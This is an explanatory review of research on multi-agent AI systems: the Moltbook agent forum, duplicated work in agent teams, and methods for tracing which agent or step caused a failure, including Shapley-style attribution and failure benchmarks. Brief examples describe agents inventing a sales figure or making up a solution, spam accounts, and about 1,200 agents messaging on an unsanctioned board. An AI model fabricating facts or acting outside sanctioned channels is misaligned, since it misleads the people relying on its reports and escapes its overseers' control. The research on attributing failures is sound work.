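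Not every account is a language-model agent acting on its own. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes a security flaw that exposed 1.5 million access keys and let anyone impersonate any agent, until the platform briefly went offline and reset the keys. According to the German broadcaster DW, critics say people seem to have written many of the posts. Other accounts look like simple scripts. The most active long-lived account in *Form Without Function* performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests a program was sending messages in batches. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies two dedicated spam campaigns.

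A scrape of the forum usually can't show where repeated comments came from. Ten thousand identical comments could come from one script, from a template that many owners gave their agents, or from models that independently produced the same text. Independent matches are unlikely for long messages but plausible for short praise. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on Moltbook talk about their identity, lacks a comparable sample from a human forum and calls this its most important gap. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the repetition is specific to agents.

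The effect of size is equally hard to isolate, because no smaller Moltbook with the same agents and rules exists, and comparing the forum with itself at an earlier date doesn't solve this. On 5 February, the check-in interval in the agents' checklist dropped from a few hours to 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% in the week before to 32.0% in the week after, and they attribute this to a surge in posts that exceeded the agents' capacity to comment. But the second week included 9 February, for which Ayan counted 371,221 posts, and 96% of these were token commands, which seldom attract comments at any volume.

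### Testing the network with planted questions

Observation alone also can't show what the agents could have done together. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an experiment on the live forum. They created probing agents, accounts that looked like ordinary participants but posted tasks with known answers and didn't steer the discussion afterwards. The researchers defined collective intelligence as a group result better than that of any member working alone.

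The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in mathematics, science and other subjects. For the second task, a probing agent posted a school mathematics problem and other probing agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and the comments gave her games per year and points per game. The third task only required agents to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number in the thread.

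| Task | Posts | Posts with comments from other agents | What the comments contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | A correct answer in 4 threads |
| Mathematics with scattered facts | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 17 comments, of which 12 attempted an answer and 11 were right |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 17 comments, of which 6 continued the count correctly |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% on the exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. On Moltbook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. The gap arises almost entirely because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

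The results are much closer on the 35 questions that received comments. Moltbook agents found four correct answers, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven. When the researchers reran the two models on the same questions for another test, GPT-5.2 got three right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got six. Thirty-five questions are too few to show whether the commenters were better or worse than a single model.

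In the other test, the researchers checked whether the discussions contained useful reasoning. They removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as extra context. Three models improved and five got worse, each by one to four questions, and one stayed the same. One comment led GPT-5.1 to abandon a wrong answer about a geometric shape, but such cases were rare. A language model judged 76.5% of the comments superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6%.

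The clearest result comes from the mathematics task, where agents nearly always succeeded when they tried to combine the scattered facts, but no agent tried on most posts. In HiddenBench, by contrast, agents had to take part in the discussion but left facts out of their messages. In the counting task, ten of the 17 comments were off-topic or spam, so even the agents that responded often ignored the instructions in the thread.

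Li, Li and colleagues argue that the lack of responses to their probing posts reflects the whole platform rather than their experiment. Their check shows that ordinary threads are shallow and that most replies are of low quality, but it doesn't measure how many posts get any reply. Ordinary posts clearly get replies more often than the probing posts did. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, 81% had comments, and even in Ayan's later data, 61.3% of conversational posts did. The probing posts may have looked unrewarding, or the accounts behind them may have been too little known. In *Form Without Function*, a poster's karma, a score based on votes, was the strongest predictor of a response, and newcomers without karma were largely ignored.

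The experiment supports the conclusion that a large population doesn't automatically solve problems together, since this requires only one counterexample. It doesn't show that the agents couldn't cooperate, or that a smaller forum would have done better. Moltbook's agents had no common goal and gained nothing by answering. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board show that agents in large groups sometimes interact intensively.

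### Duplicated work in deployed teams

Developers of deployed teams have a reason to look for duplicated work, because the agents share a task and somebody pays for the result. They report examples rather than measured rates, but they often identify the cause.

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search the web in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave the subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To solve this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent a specific objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits.

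Dividing work in advance is harder when it doesn't split into obvious parts. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported on 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large test, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new one, so that different agents found different bugs.

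Preventing duplication can also waste more time than it saves. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in January 2026 on projects with hundreds of agents. In an early design, all agents had equal status and used locks so that no two took the same task. Agents held the locks for too long, and twenty agents achieved only about as much as two or three. Cursor replaced this design with planners that create tasks and workers that complete them without coordinating with each other.

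## Why is it hard to say which interaction caused an outcome?

When twenty agents achieve no more than two or three would, or sixteen agents overwrite one another's fixes, a developer needs to know what to change. The transcripts show what the agents did, but not what would have happened if an agent or a message had been different.

### Comparing a run with what would have happened

Suppose a run either succeeds or fails. Because agents' outputs vary, a change to the run, such as removing one message, alters the probability of success:

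effect = P(success with the change) − P(success without it)

An investigator can test a message's influence by deleting it, correcting it, or replacing it with neutral text of the same length, and each change may give a different result. The result also depends on the message's apparent source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved the same wrong claim between a model's own thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or memory. The move changed the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

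The usual way to measure a whole agent's effect is to remove it and run everything else again. The leave-one-out effect is the outcome with all agents minus the outcome without that agent.

Without such a comparison, it is easy to mistake something that accompanies a failure for its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.6% of the tasks, the harmful content was delivered in a response from a service, so the similar share among successful attacks, 84.9%, is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether the route made any difference.

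Few researchers test what would have happened if an interaction had gone differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue from it, and the other found three. Many papers define a cause by what would have happened otherwise, but then rely on a person or a model to estimate that from the transcript.

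### Backup causes and joint causes

Even with perfect reruns, removing one agent at a time can give misleading results. Suppose agents A and B review a program and both find the same bug. Either report is enough to get it fixed. In a second case, A and B each write half of a program, which works only if both halves are present. The table gives the outcome for each possible team, with 1 for success.

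| Agents taking part | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

When either agent is enough to produce the outcome, removing only A or only B leaves the outcome at 1. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, even though removing both agents would reduce the outcome to 0. When both agents are needed, each leave-one-out effect is 1, so the two effects add up to twice the outcome.

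The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's added contribution over all orders in which the agents could join. If either agent is enough, A adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, for an average of one half. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which also averages one half. B gets the same value in both cases. For N agents, the formula is

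φᵢ = Σ [s! (N − s − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i, s is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the outcome when only that group takes part. The agents' values always add up to the full team's outcome minus the outcome with no agents. Of the ten code reviewers, the eight who reported the missing password check would each get one eighth of the credit, and the other two would get none.

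Unlike the leave-one-out effects, the Shapley value doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because A and B get one half each in both. Yet the developer can save money by dropping one of the two reviewers, and can't drop either of the two programmers. The Shapley value also requires outcomes for teams that nobody would normally run. A team without its orchestrator may stall, which is little evidence of what the orchestrator contributed to this particular run.

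Some backup causes leave no trace in the transcripts. Suppose agent B finds a bug, sees that agent A has already reported it, and moves on without mentioning the bug. The transcripts show only A's report, so a reader would give A all the credit. But if A had been missing, B would have reported the bug. A caused this report but made no difference to whether anyone reported the bug. An investigator therefore has to decide whether to explain A's report or the fact that the bug was reported at all.

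Steps can be redundant in the same way. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) generates a new version of one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For steps that interact, it estimates Shapley values. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation covers only two synthetic causal models.

### Influence that passes through other agents

A message can affect agents that never read it. Suppose a reviewer writes that a test file is obsolete, a second agent deletes the file, and a third approves the release because no tests fail. The third agent may have acted sensibly on what it saw. Qi and colleagues describe research that divides an action's total effect into effects through other agents' later actions and effects through changes to the environment.

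So it matters where a rerun begins. If the investigator corrects the reviewer's message only in the history that the third agent reads, the file is still missing. This test measures the direct effect of the text on the third agent in an already damaged project. It also puts the agent in a situation that might never arise naturally, where it reads that the file is needed but can't find it. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart from before the reviewer wrote the message.

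Effects through the environment can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug came with a correctly repaired copy of the project, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of the earlier repairs. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures.

Restarting a run from an early point can change everything afterwards, including things that have nothing to do with the message. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rerun whole tasks. Its method keeps everything before a decision fixed, changes only the model's input at that point, and compares the model's responses. This takes less computation and is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how the change affects the rest of the run.

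Direct effects can sometimes be measured without reruns. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) delete one part of an agent's history at a time and calculate how much less probable the agent's recorded action becomes. Across 1,349 trajectories, this method ranked the part labelled as the main cause first in 53.7% of cases. For unsafe actions, it succeeded 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% when other steps lay between them. This may be because the later steps repeat or build on the cause, so deleting the cause alone changes little. The method attributes an action to parts of a single agent's history, not to members of a team.

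### Reruns with different results

A failed run can succeed the second time even if nobody changes anything, so a success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. Canale and Soulis (2026) account for this in *ReplayRCA* by comparing each correction with a placebo. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before that step, take the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

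The test uses single agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Canale and Soulis started with 78 tasks on which an agent failed at least two of three attempts, then dropped 16 because the agent recovered too often during the placebo reruns. Dropping these tasks makes effects easier to measure but excludes the failures in which chance played the largest part. The best of 13 models raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and no model could repair five of the 62 remaining failures. A successful repair also needn't identify the original cause, since a well-chosen later action can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

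Restoring a run to an earlier moment is error-prone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that only the environment could vary, then restored each state five times from identical snapshots. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

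The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved this too, all 24 states matched the original. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would comparing final scores, which were the same every time. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a language model does. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. If so, researchers can only compare success rates over many runs.

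### How the number of reruns grows

The number of runs required depends mainly on the size of the effect. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, an investigator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each arm, meaning with and without the change. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,200 runs per arm, or roughly 40,000.

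In a larger population, each agent usually has less effect on the outcome. If one agent's effect shrinks as 1/N, the denominator shrinks as 1/N², so the number of runs needed grows as N². The table assumes that a team has a success rate of one half without a particular agent and that adding the agent raises that rate by 1/N. The last column gives the number of runs needed to test every agent once, with a shared comparison arm.

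| Agents | Effect of one agent | Runs per arm | Runs to test every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 385 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 1 point | 39,200 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 3.9 billion |

Each run in the bottom row involves about a thousand agents. If none of them had any effect, testing each one at the 5% significance level would still flag about 50. A stricter level would avoid most of these false alarms but require even more runs.

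One agent's effect can shrink more slowly than 1/N. In an evenly balanced vote among N independent agents, it shrinks as 1/√N, and the number of runs needed to detect it grows in proportion to N. An orchestrator that handles every message can decide the outcome in a population of any size. Backup causes, by contrast, reduce an agent's effect. Among the thousand code reviewers, they make each reviewer's effect on finding the timing fault too small to detect with any feasible number of reruns.

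Investigators can also reduce the number of runs they need by exposing both arms to the same random events, so that their results vary together. Removing agents in groups helps even more. If the effects add up, removing 100 of the 1,000 agents lowers the success rate by ten points, which takes about 385 runs per arm to detect. But the result applies to the group as a whole and doesn't identify which agents within it were responsible.

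### Context that nobody logged

An investigator may also misjudge an agent if the log leaves out what the agent saw. If the log shows only that an agent used an outdated price, the agent may have ignored the new price or never received it. The developer should examine the agent in the first case and the source of its information in the second.

Gaps like this affect *Who&When*, the best-known test of failure tracing. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which uses 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Of the logs, 126 are short and come from teams that a program assembled for the task, and 58 are longer and come from Magentic-One,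 a hand-built team of five agents.

These logs contain the agents' outputs but not the full inputs to each model call. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably trace the failure from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs that record each agent's instructions, the messages it could see, its settings and its tool results. When they hid this information from a tracing agent, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in naming the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in naming the step. The agents' inputs mattered most. Hiding only those inputs reduced accuracy in naming the step to 19%.

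### Which mistake counts as decisive?

Investigators with a complete log can still disagree about what caused an outcome, because they may define "cause" differently. Qi and colleagues warn in their survey that researchers sometimes confuse the point at which a failure becomes visible, the event that triggered it, and the agent that should bear responsibility.

*Who&When* looks for the first mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If τ is the failed trajectory, τ′ is the version with one agent's action at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, then the mistake is decisive when

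Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. Under the definition, later actions are also adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, the definition makes almost any first mistake decisive as long as the team can still recover, because every agent acts correctly from then on. *ReplayRCA* sets a harder test because the original agent has to continue with all its weaknesses.

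TraceElephant attributes a failure to the last missed chance to recover, formally defined as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. When agents' outputs vary, some lucky continuation could nearly always succeed, so applying this definition strictly would often put the failure at the very end. In practice, the annotators considered each agent's role. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, they assigned the failure to that agent.

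Suppose a researcher agent invents a sales figure at step 4, a verifier approves it at step 6, and a writer puts it into the final report at step 9. *Who&When* would name the researcher and step 4, while TraceElephant would name the verifier and step 6. Both mistakes caused the failure, because correcting either would have prevented it. A rerun can't show which benchmark's rule is right. The choice of rule depends on whether the developer wants fewer invented figures or better checking.

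*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction would fully repair, which is to name the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA named step 12, although the assistant might have had no reason to make anything up if step 8 had returned complete definitions. The method used language models to estimate the effect of each correction and didn't rerun the team.

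Another approach allows more than one answer. *ASCon* (2026) defines the task as finding every faulty agent, along with its faulty steps and the types of failure. This fits joint causes better, but it doesn't determine how much each cause contributed.

### How well does tracing work in small teams?

The *Who&When* labels took the three experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed these until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could assign the labels. They gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On the longer logs, no method found the right step more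 than about 9% of the time.

TraceElephant's more complete logs allowed better results, as the averages over its three systems show.

| Method | Right answer to the task supplied? | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that searches the log | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Agent that searches the log and reruns steps | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Agent that searches the log | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
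| Agent that searches the log and reruns steps | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |

Reruns raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues call this a 10% improvement, but that is six more correct steps among 220 failures. The reruns only check candidates the same agent already proposed from the log, so they can't help much if the real cause isn't among them.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% when the labelled mistake fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the final third. An early planning mistake may not show until much later, when it is harder to connect with the result.

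The labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, the TraceElephant annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases together, so a tracing method may lose points for choosing an answer that one annotator initially chose.

Later methods have done better on *Who&When*. DCFA, published in September 2026 and tested with six models, builds a graph of which steps depend on which, then examines the steps around the likeliest mistake. In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) introduced EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA works backwards from the wrong result through the information that led to it, and also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It collects at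 most four candidates and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. In the same month, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models directly, without these extra steps. The table compares how often each approach named the right step.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
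| Step-by-step prompting, a method from 2025 | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, best model on each set | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

These figures don't provide a reliable ranking. DCFA is given the correct answer to the task, while EMFA works without it, as investigators often must. EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method on the long logs amounts to two logs out of 58. With three other models in place of GPT-4o, EMFA scored only about 40% on the short logs, below the earlier method's 45.6%. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 probably means 11 correct answers out of 28. Still, recent models that simply read the log seem to do about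 as well as the specialised methods, and much better than the models of 2025 did.

Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the exact step, since one agent usually takes many steps. EMFA identified the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 74.1% of the long ones. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide whose instructions to revise, but not to find the message that misled the team.

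Zheng and colleagues also found that small models may contain more information about the mistake than appears in their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to identify the step labelled as the mistake. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's own answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may also have picked up where the benchmark's mistakes tend to occur.

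Benchmarks can contain shortcuts. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites, but did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm. TraceElephant is less open to this shortcut because the labelled mistakes in its hand-built systems are concentrated in the early steps. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step reduced its score by 17.1 points.

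Newer benchmarks are larger or contain longer runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels, which its creators obtained by replaying runs up to a chosen point and inserting one error. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but such failures may be simpler than natural ones with several causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on this benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly saturated and tests its own system only on 1,750 runs with several agents. *CoLFA* (2026), a method published after EMFA, also uses the LongRCA benchmark, where it reports how often a prediction falls within five steps of the labelled mistake.

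DCFA and EMFA use a language model to judge what a correction would have done, and the *Who&When* labels come from experts who also relied on judgement. A high score therefore shows agreement with experts, which is useful but does not establish the cause. *ReplayRCA* tests the correction instead, though so far only with single agents.

None of these results measure how well tracing works in populations. The multi-agent tests cover teams of a few agents, and a fifth of TraceElephant's failures come from a system with only one. *Who&When* and TraceElephant also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, which gives "earliest mistake" a clear meaning. In a population, many agents act at once, and there may be no single order of events. There are also far more possible answers. On the long *Who&When* logs, which have at most 130 steps, random guessing finds the right step about 4% of the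 time. If a thousand agents took 50 steps each, it would find the right step once in 50,000 attempts, assuming there was only one decisive step.

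## Can an outcome be divided among thousands or millions of agents?

An investigator can give every agent a share of the outcome instead of searching for one decisive mistake. The Shapley value does this for small teams, but computing it requires the outcome of every possible group of agents, and each added agent doubles the number of groups. Twenty agents can form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) groups, including the empty one.

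*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran every possible group of agents from teams of four to six. On 100 web research tasks, this cost an average of $1,417 per topology, or about $62 per group. At that rate, computing exact Shapley values for 20 agents would cost about $65 million.

### Cheaper ways to remove agents

Calculating leave-one-out effects takes only one run with the whole team and one without each agent, which cost $513 on the same tasks. The effects usually ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how Lu and colleagues changed the agents. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 for an office-task team in which two agents had identical roles. The second of these agents added nothing to the full team, and most agents had effects near zero. Such redundancy is likely to be common in large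 populations of similar agents.

The Banzhaf value averages an agent's added contribution over all groups of the other agents, with equal weight for each group:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ᴺ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Researchers can use randomly drawn groups to estimate an agent's Banzhaf value, which is the average difference the agent makes across all possible groups of the other agents, but these values needn't add up to the outcome. When eight code reviewers find the same password bug, each makes a difference only in groups that contain none of the other seven, which is one group in 128. Their eight Banzhaf values of 1/128 add up to one sixteenth, while their Shapley values add up to one, the whole outcome.

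Sampling can also approximate the Shapley value. The investigator draws a random order, lets the agents join one by one, records how much each changes the outcome, and averages over many orders. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied this method to single actions in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network. To check it, they calculated exact values for four agents acting five times each, a total of 20 actions and about a million possible groups of actions. With 1,000 random orders, the estimates had a similarity of at least 0.99 to the exact values, where 1 is a perfect match. That takes about 20,000 evaluations, about 2% of the number needed for the exact calculation.

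The main simulations had 10 or 20 agents and roughly 270 to 410 actions per run, so 1,000 orderings required hundreds of thousands of evaluations. To limit the computation in each evaluation, Tang and colleagues replayed the recorded actions in a group and replaced all others with actions that experts had marked as safe. This could change the simulated prices or opinions, but the agents could not change their actions in response.

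*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* therefore gives too high a figure for such methods in its overview, at about a thousand agents. It cites two papers for this figure. In one, Tang and colleagues went up to 20 agents, and in the other, Lu and colleagues went up to six and didn't test the Banzhaf value.

Another way to save money is to avoid reruns. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to trace each scored part of the final answer back through the messages of a single recorded run. The model identifies which agents supplied what the answer needed, and the method calculates the Shapley value from those dependencies. For example, if agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E bases the answer on B's original version, then B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

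On medical questions with three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running all the groups, as expected when one run replaces seven. Its rankings agreed fairly well with the exact ones (a rank correlation of 0.814). But it can't credit silent backups, which leave no trace in a recorded run.

### Raising all agents together

The Aumann–Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, doesn't form groups at all. It treats each agent as something that can be present to any degree, and raises all agents from absent to fully present at the same time. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* applies it in four steps:

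1. Describe each agent i by a few numbers zᵢ, such as its followers and posts.
2. Choose a smooth measure f that turns all agents' numbers into one number for the population.
3. Start from a baseline z⁰, usually zero, and raise every agent's numbers towards their actual values in the same proportion τ, from 0 to 1.
4. At each point, calculate how much a small increase in each agent's numbers would change f, and add up these marginal effects along the path.

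Written as a formula, with d running over the numbers that describe an agent, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ_d (zᵢ,d − z⁰_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ,d (z⁰ + τ(z − z⁰)) dτ

For example, suppose one agent writes one post, another writes three, and the measure is the square of the total, which is 16. When both agents are at a fraction τ of their activity, the total is 4τ, and a small increase in posts raises the measure at a rate of 8τ per post. This rate averages 4 as τ goes from 0 to 1, so the agents' shares are 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 4 = 12. The leave-one-out effects are 7 and 15, which add up to 22 instead of 16.

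The ordinary Shapley values are also 4 and 12 here, but the two methods can give different results. If the measure is the cube of the total, the Aumann–Shapley shares are 16 and 48, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45.

Both methods satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change in the measure from the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** agents with the same effect on the measure get the same share.
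- **Dummy:** an agent that doesn't affect the measure gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a measure is the sum of two others, each agent's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy all of these axioms except efficiency. The axioms guarantee a consistent division of the chosen measure, but not that the measure describes what caused the outcome.

On a desktop-class processor, the Aumann–Shapley method divided one measure among a million accounts in about 9 milliseconds, while sampled Shapley values for the same measure took about 930 seconds. Both methods can handle a million agents if the measure can be recalculated from a formula, without running the agents again.

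### Who made a topic popular on Bluesky?

The Bluesky data run from 7 to 20 April 2026 and cover five topics: Mythos (a technology topic), Donald Trump's tariffs, the Masters golf tournament, Earth Day and WrestleMania. For each topic, an account's three numbers are the logarithms of one plus its followers (a), its posts on the topic (b) and the replies those posts received (c). The main measure, called heat, multiplies the averages of these numbers over all accounts:

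heat = log(1 + ā × b̄ × c̄)

The researchers divided the accounts into the most-followed 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%. They compared the full population with panels of 100 accounts. To imitate studies that simulate only prominent users, they drew visibility panels at random from the 5% of accounts that scored highest on followers and engagement with the topic. As a control, they drew other panels at random from all accounts. The table shows how the heat for Mythos divides, averaged over ten panels of each kind.

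| Accounts included | Most-followed 1% | Next 9% | Least-followed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,671,587 | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
| 100, chosen for visibility | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 100, random | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |
| 1,000, random | 1.9% | 22.0% | 76.1% |
| 10,000, random | 4.2% | 14.9% | 80.8% |
| 100,000, random | 3.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |

The least-followed 90% of users accounted for 68.4% to 82.3% of the heat on the five topics, and their share was smaller in the visibility panels for every topic. The paper concludes that ordinary users together account for most of the attribution and that panels of prominent users obscure this.

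The first part of that conclusion depends heavily on how the measure was built. For heat, the integral simplifies to

share of account i = (1/3) × (aᵢ/Σa + bᵢ/Σb + cᵢ/Σc)

so each share is just the average of an account's shares of three totals. Because the totals are sums of logarithms, an account with a million followers counts only three times as much as an account with a hundred. With such compressed numbers, 90% of the accounts will tend to hold most of the total.

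A third of the heat is also divided among accounts by follower count alone, whether or not they took part. Only about 5,000 to 10,000 accounts were active on each topic, at most 0.6% of the population, so nearly all of that third goes to accounts that posted nothing about the topic. Another third depends on replies, and the credit for a reply goes to the account that received it, not the one that wrote it.

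Other reasonable choices produce different answers. The study also used a simple average of a + b + c, the variance of that sum across accounts, and the Gini mean difference, which reflects how far apart pairs of accounts are. These are the shares of the least-followed 90% for Mythos:

| Measure | All accounts | Visibility panels of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 82.7% | 4.2% |
| Heat | 76.4% | 52.0% |
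| Gini mean difference | 57.3% | 1.0% |
| Variance | 48.1% | 0.9% |

For the last two measures, accounts below the average can have negative shares, so the percentages are net figures. The shares also depend on how accounts are grouped. The most-followed 1% held 3.7% of the heat, while the 1% with the most posts held 14.0%.

### Does a study need the whole population?

The paper calls a measure linear if it is an average of separate contributions from each agent. A theorem in the paper shows that, for linear measures, the shares in a small sample can always be converted into the same agents' shares in the full population by multiplying them all by one common factor. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear measures.

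Multiplying every agent's share in a sample by the same factor does not always give the agents' shares in the full group. Suppose three agents have the values 1, 1 and 2, and the measure is the sum of the products of all pairs, divided by the square of the number of agents. In the full group, their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. In a sample of only the first and third agents, each gets 50%. To recover the full-group shares, the first agent's share must be multiplied by 3/5 and the third's by 4/5.

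According to the abstract, a common factor exists "exactly when" the measure is linear. For nonlinear measures, however, the researchers prove only that the repair can fail for particular ones, and leave open whether it can fail for all of them. On the Bluesky data, the best common factor for heat left an error of 10% to 30% of the size of the shares. For variance and the Gini measure, the error was about 90% or more.

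The theorem also has less to do with the Bluesky result than the paper suggests. Its correction multiplies the shares of all the accounts in a panel by a common factor. This leaves the proportions between groups unchanged and can't restore the accounts left out, so it can't correct a panel with too many prominent accounts. Although the simple average is linear and its shares can be repaired in the theorem's sense, the visibility panels reduced the share of the least-followed 90% from 82.7% to 4.2%, the largest drop of the four measures.

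The random panels show that the main problem is how accounts are selected. A random panel of 100,000 accounts, about 6% of the population, came within half a percentage point of the full result for every group. Visibility panels didn't improve with size until they already included all the prominent accounts. The paper acknowledges that its result applies to biased samples, not to small samples in general, although its abstract calls full-scale attribution "a requirement" for nonlinear measures.

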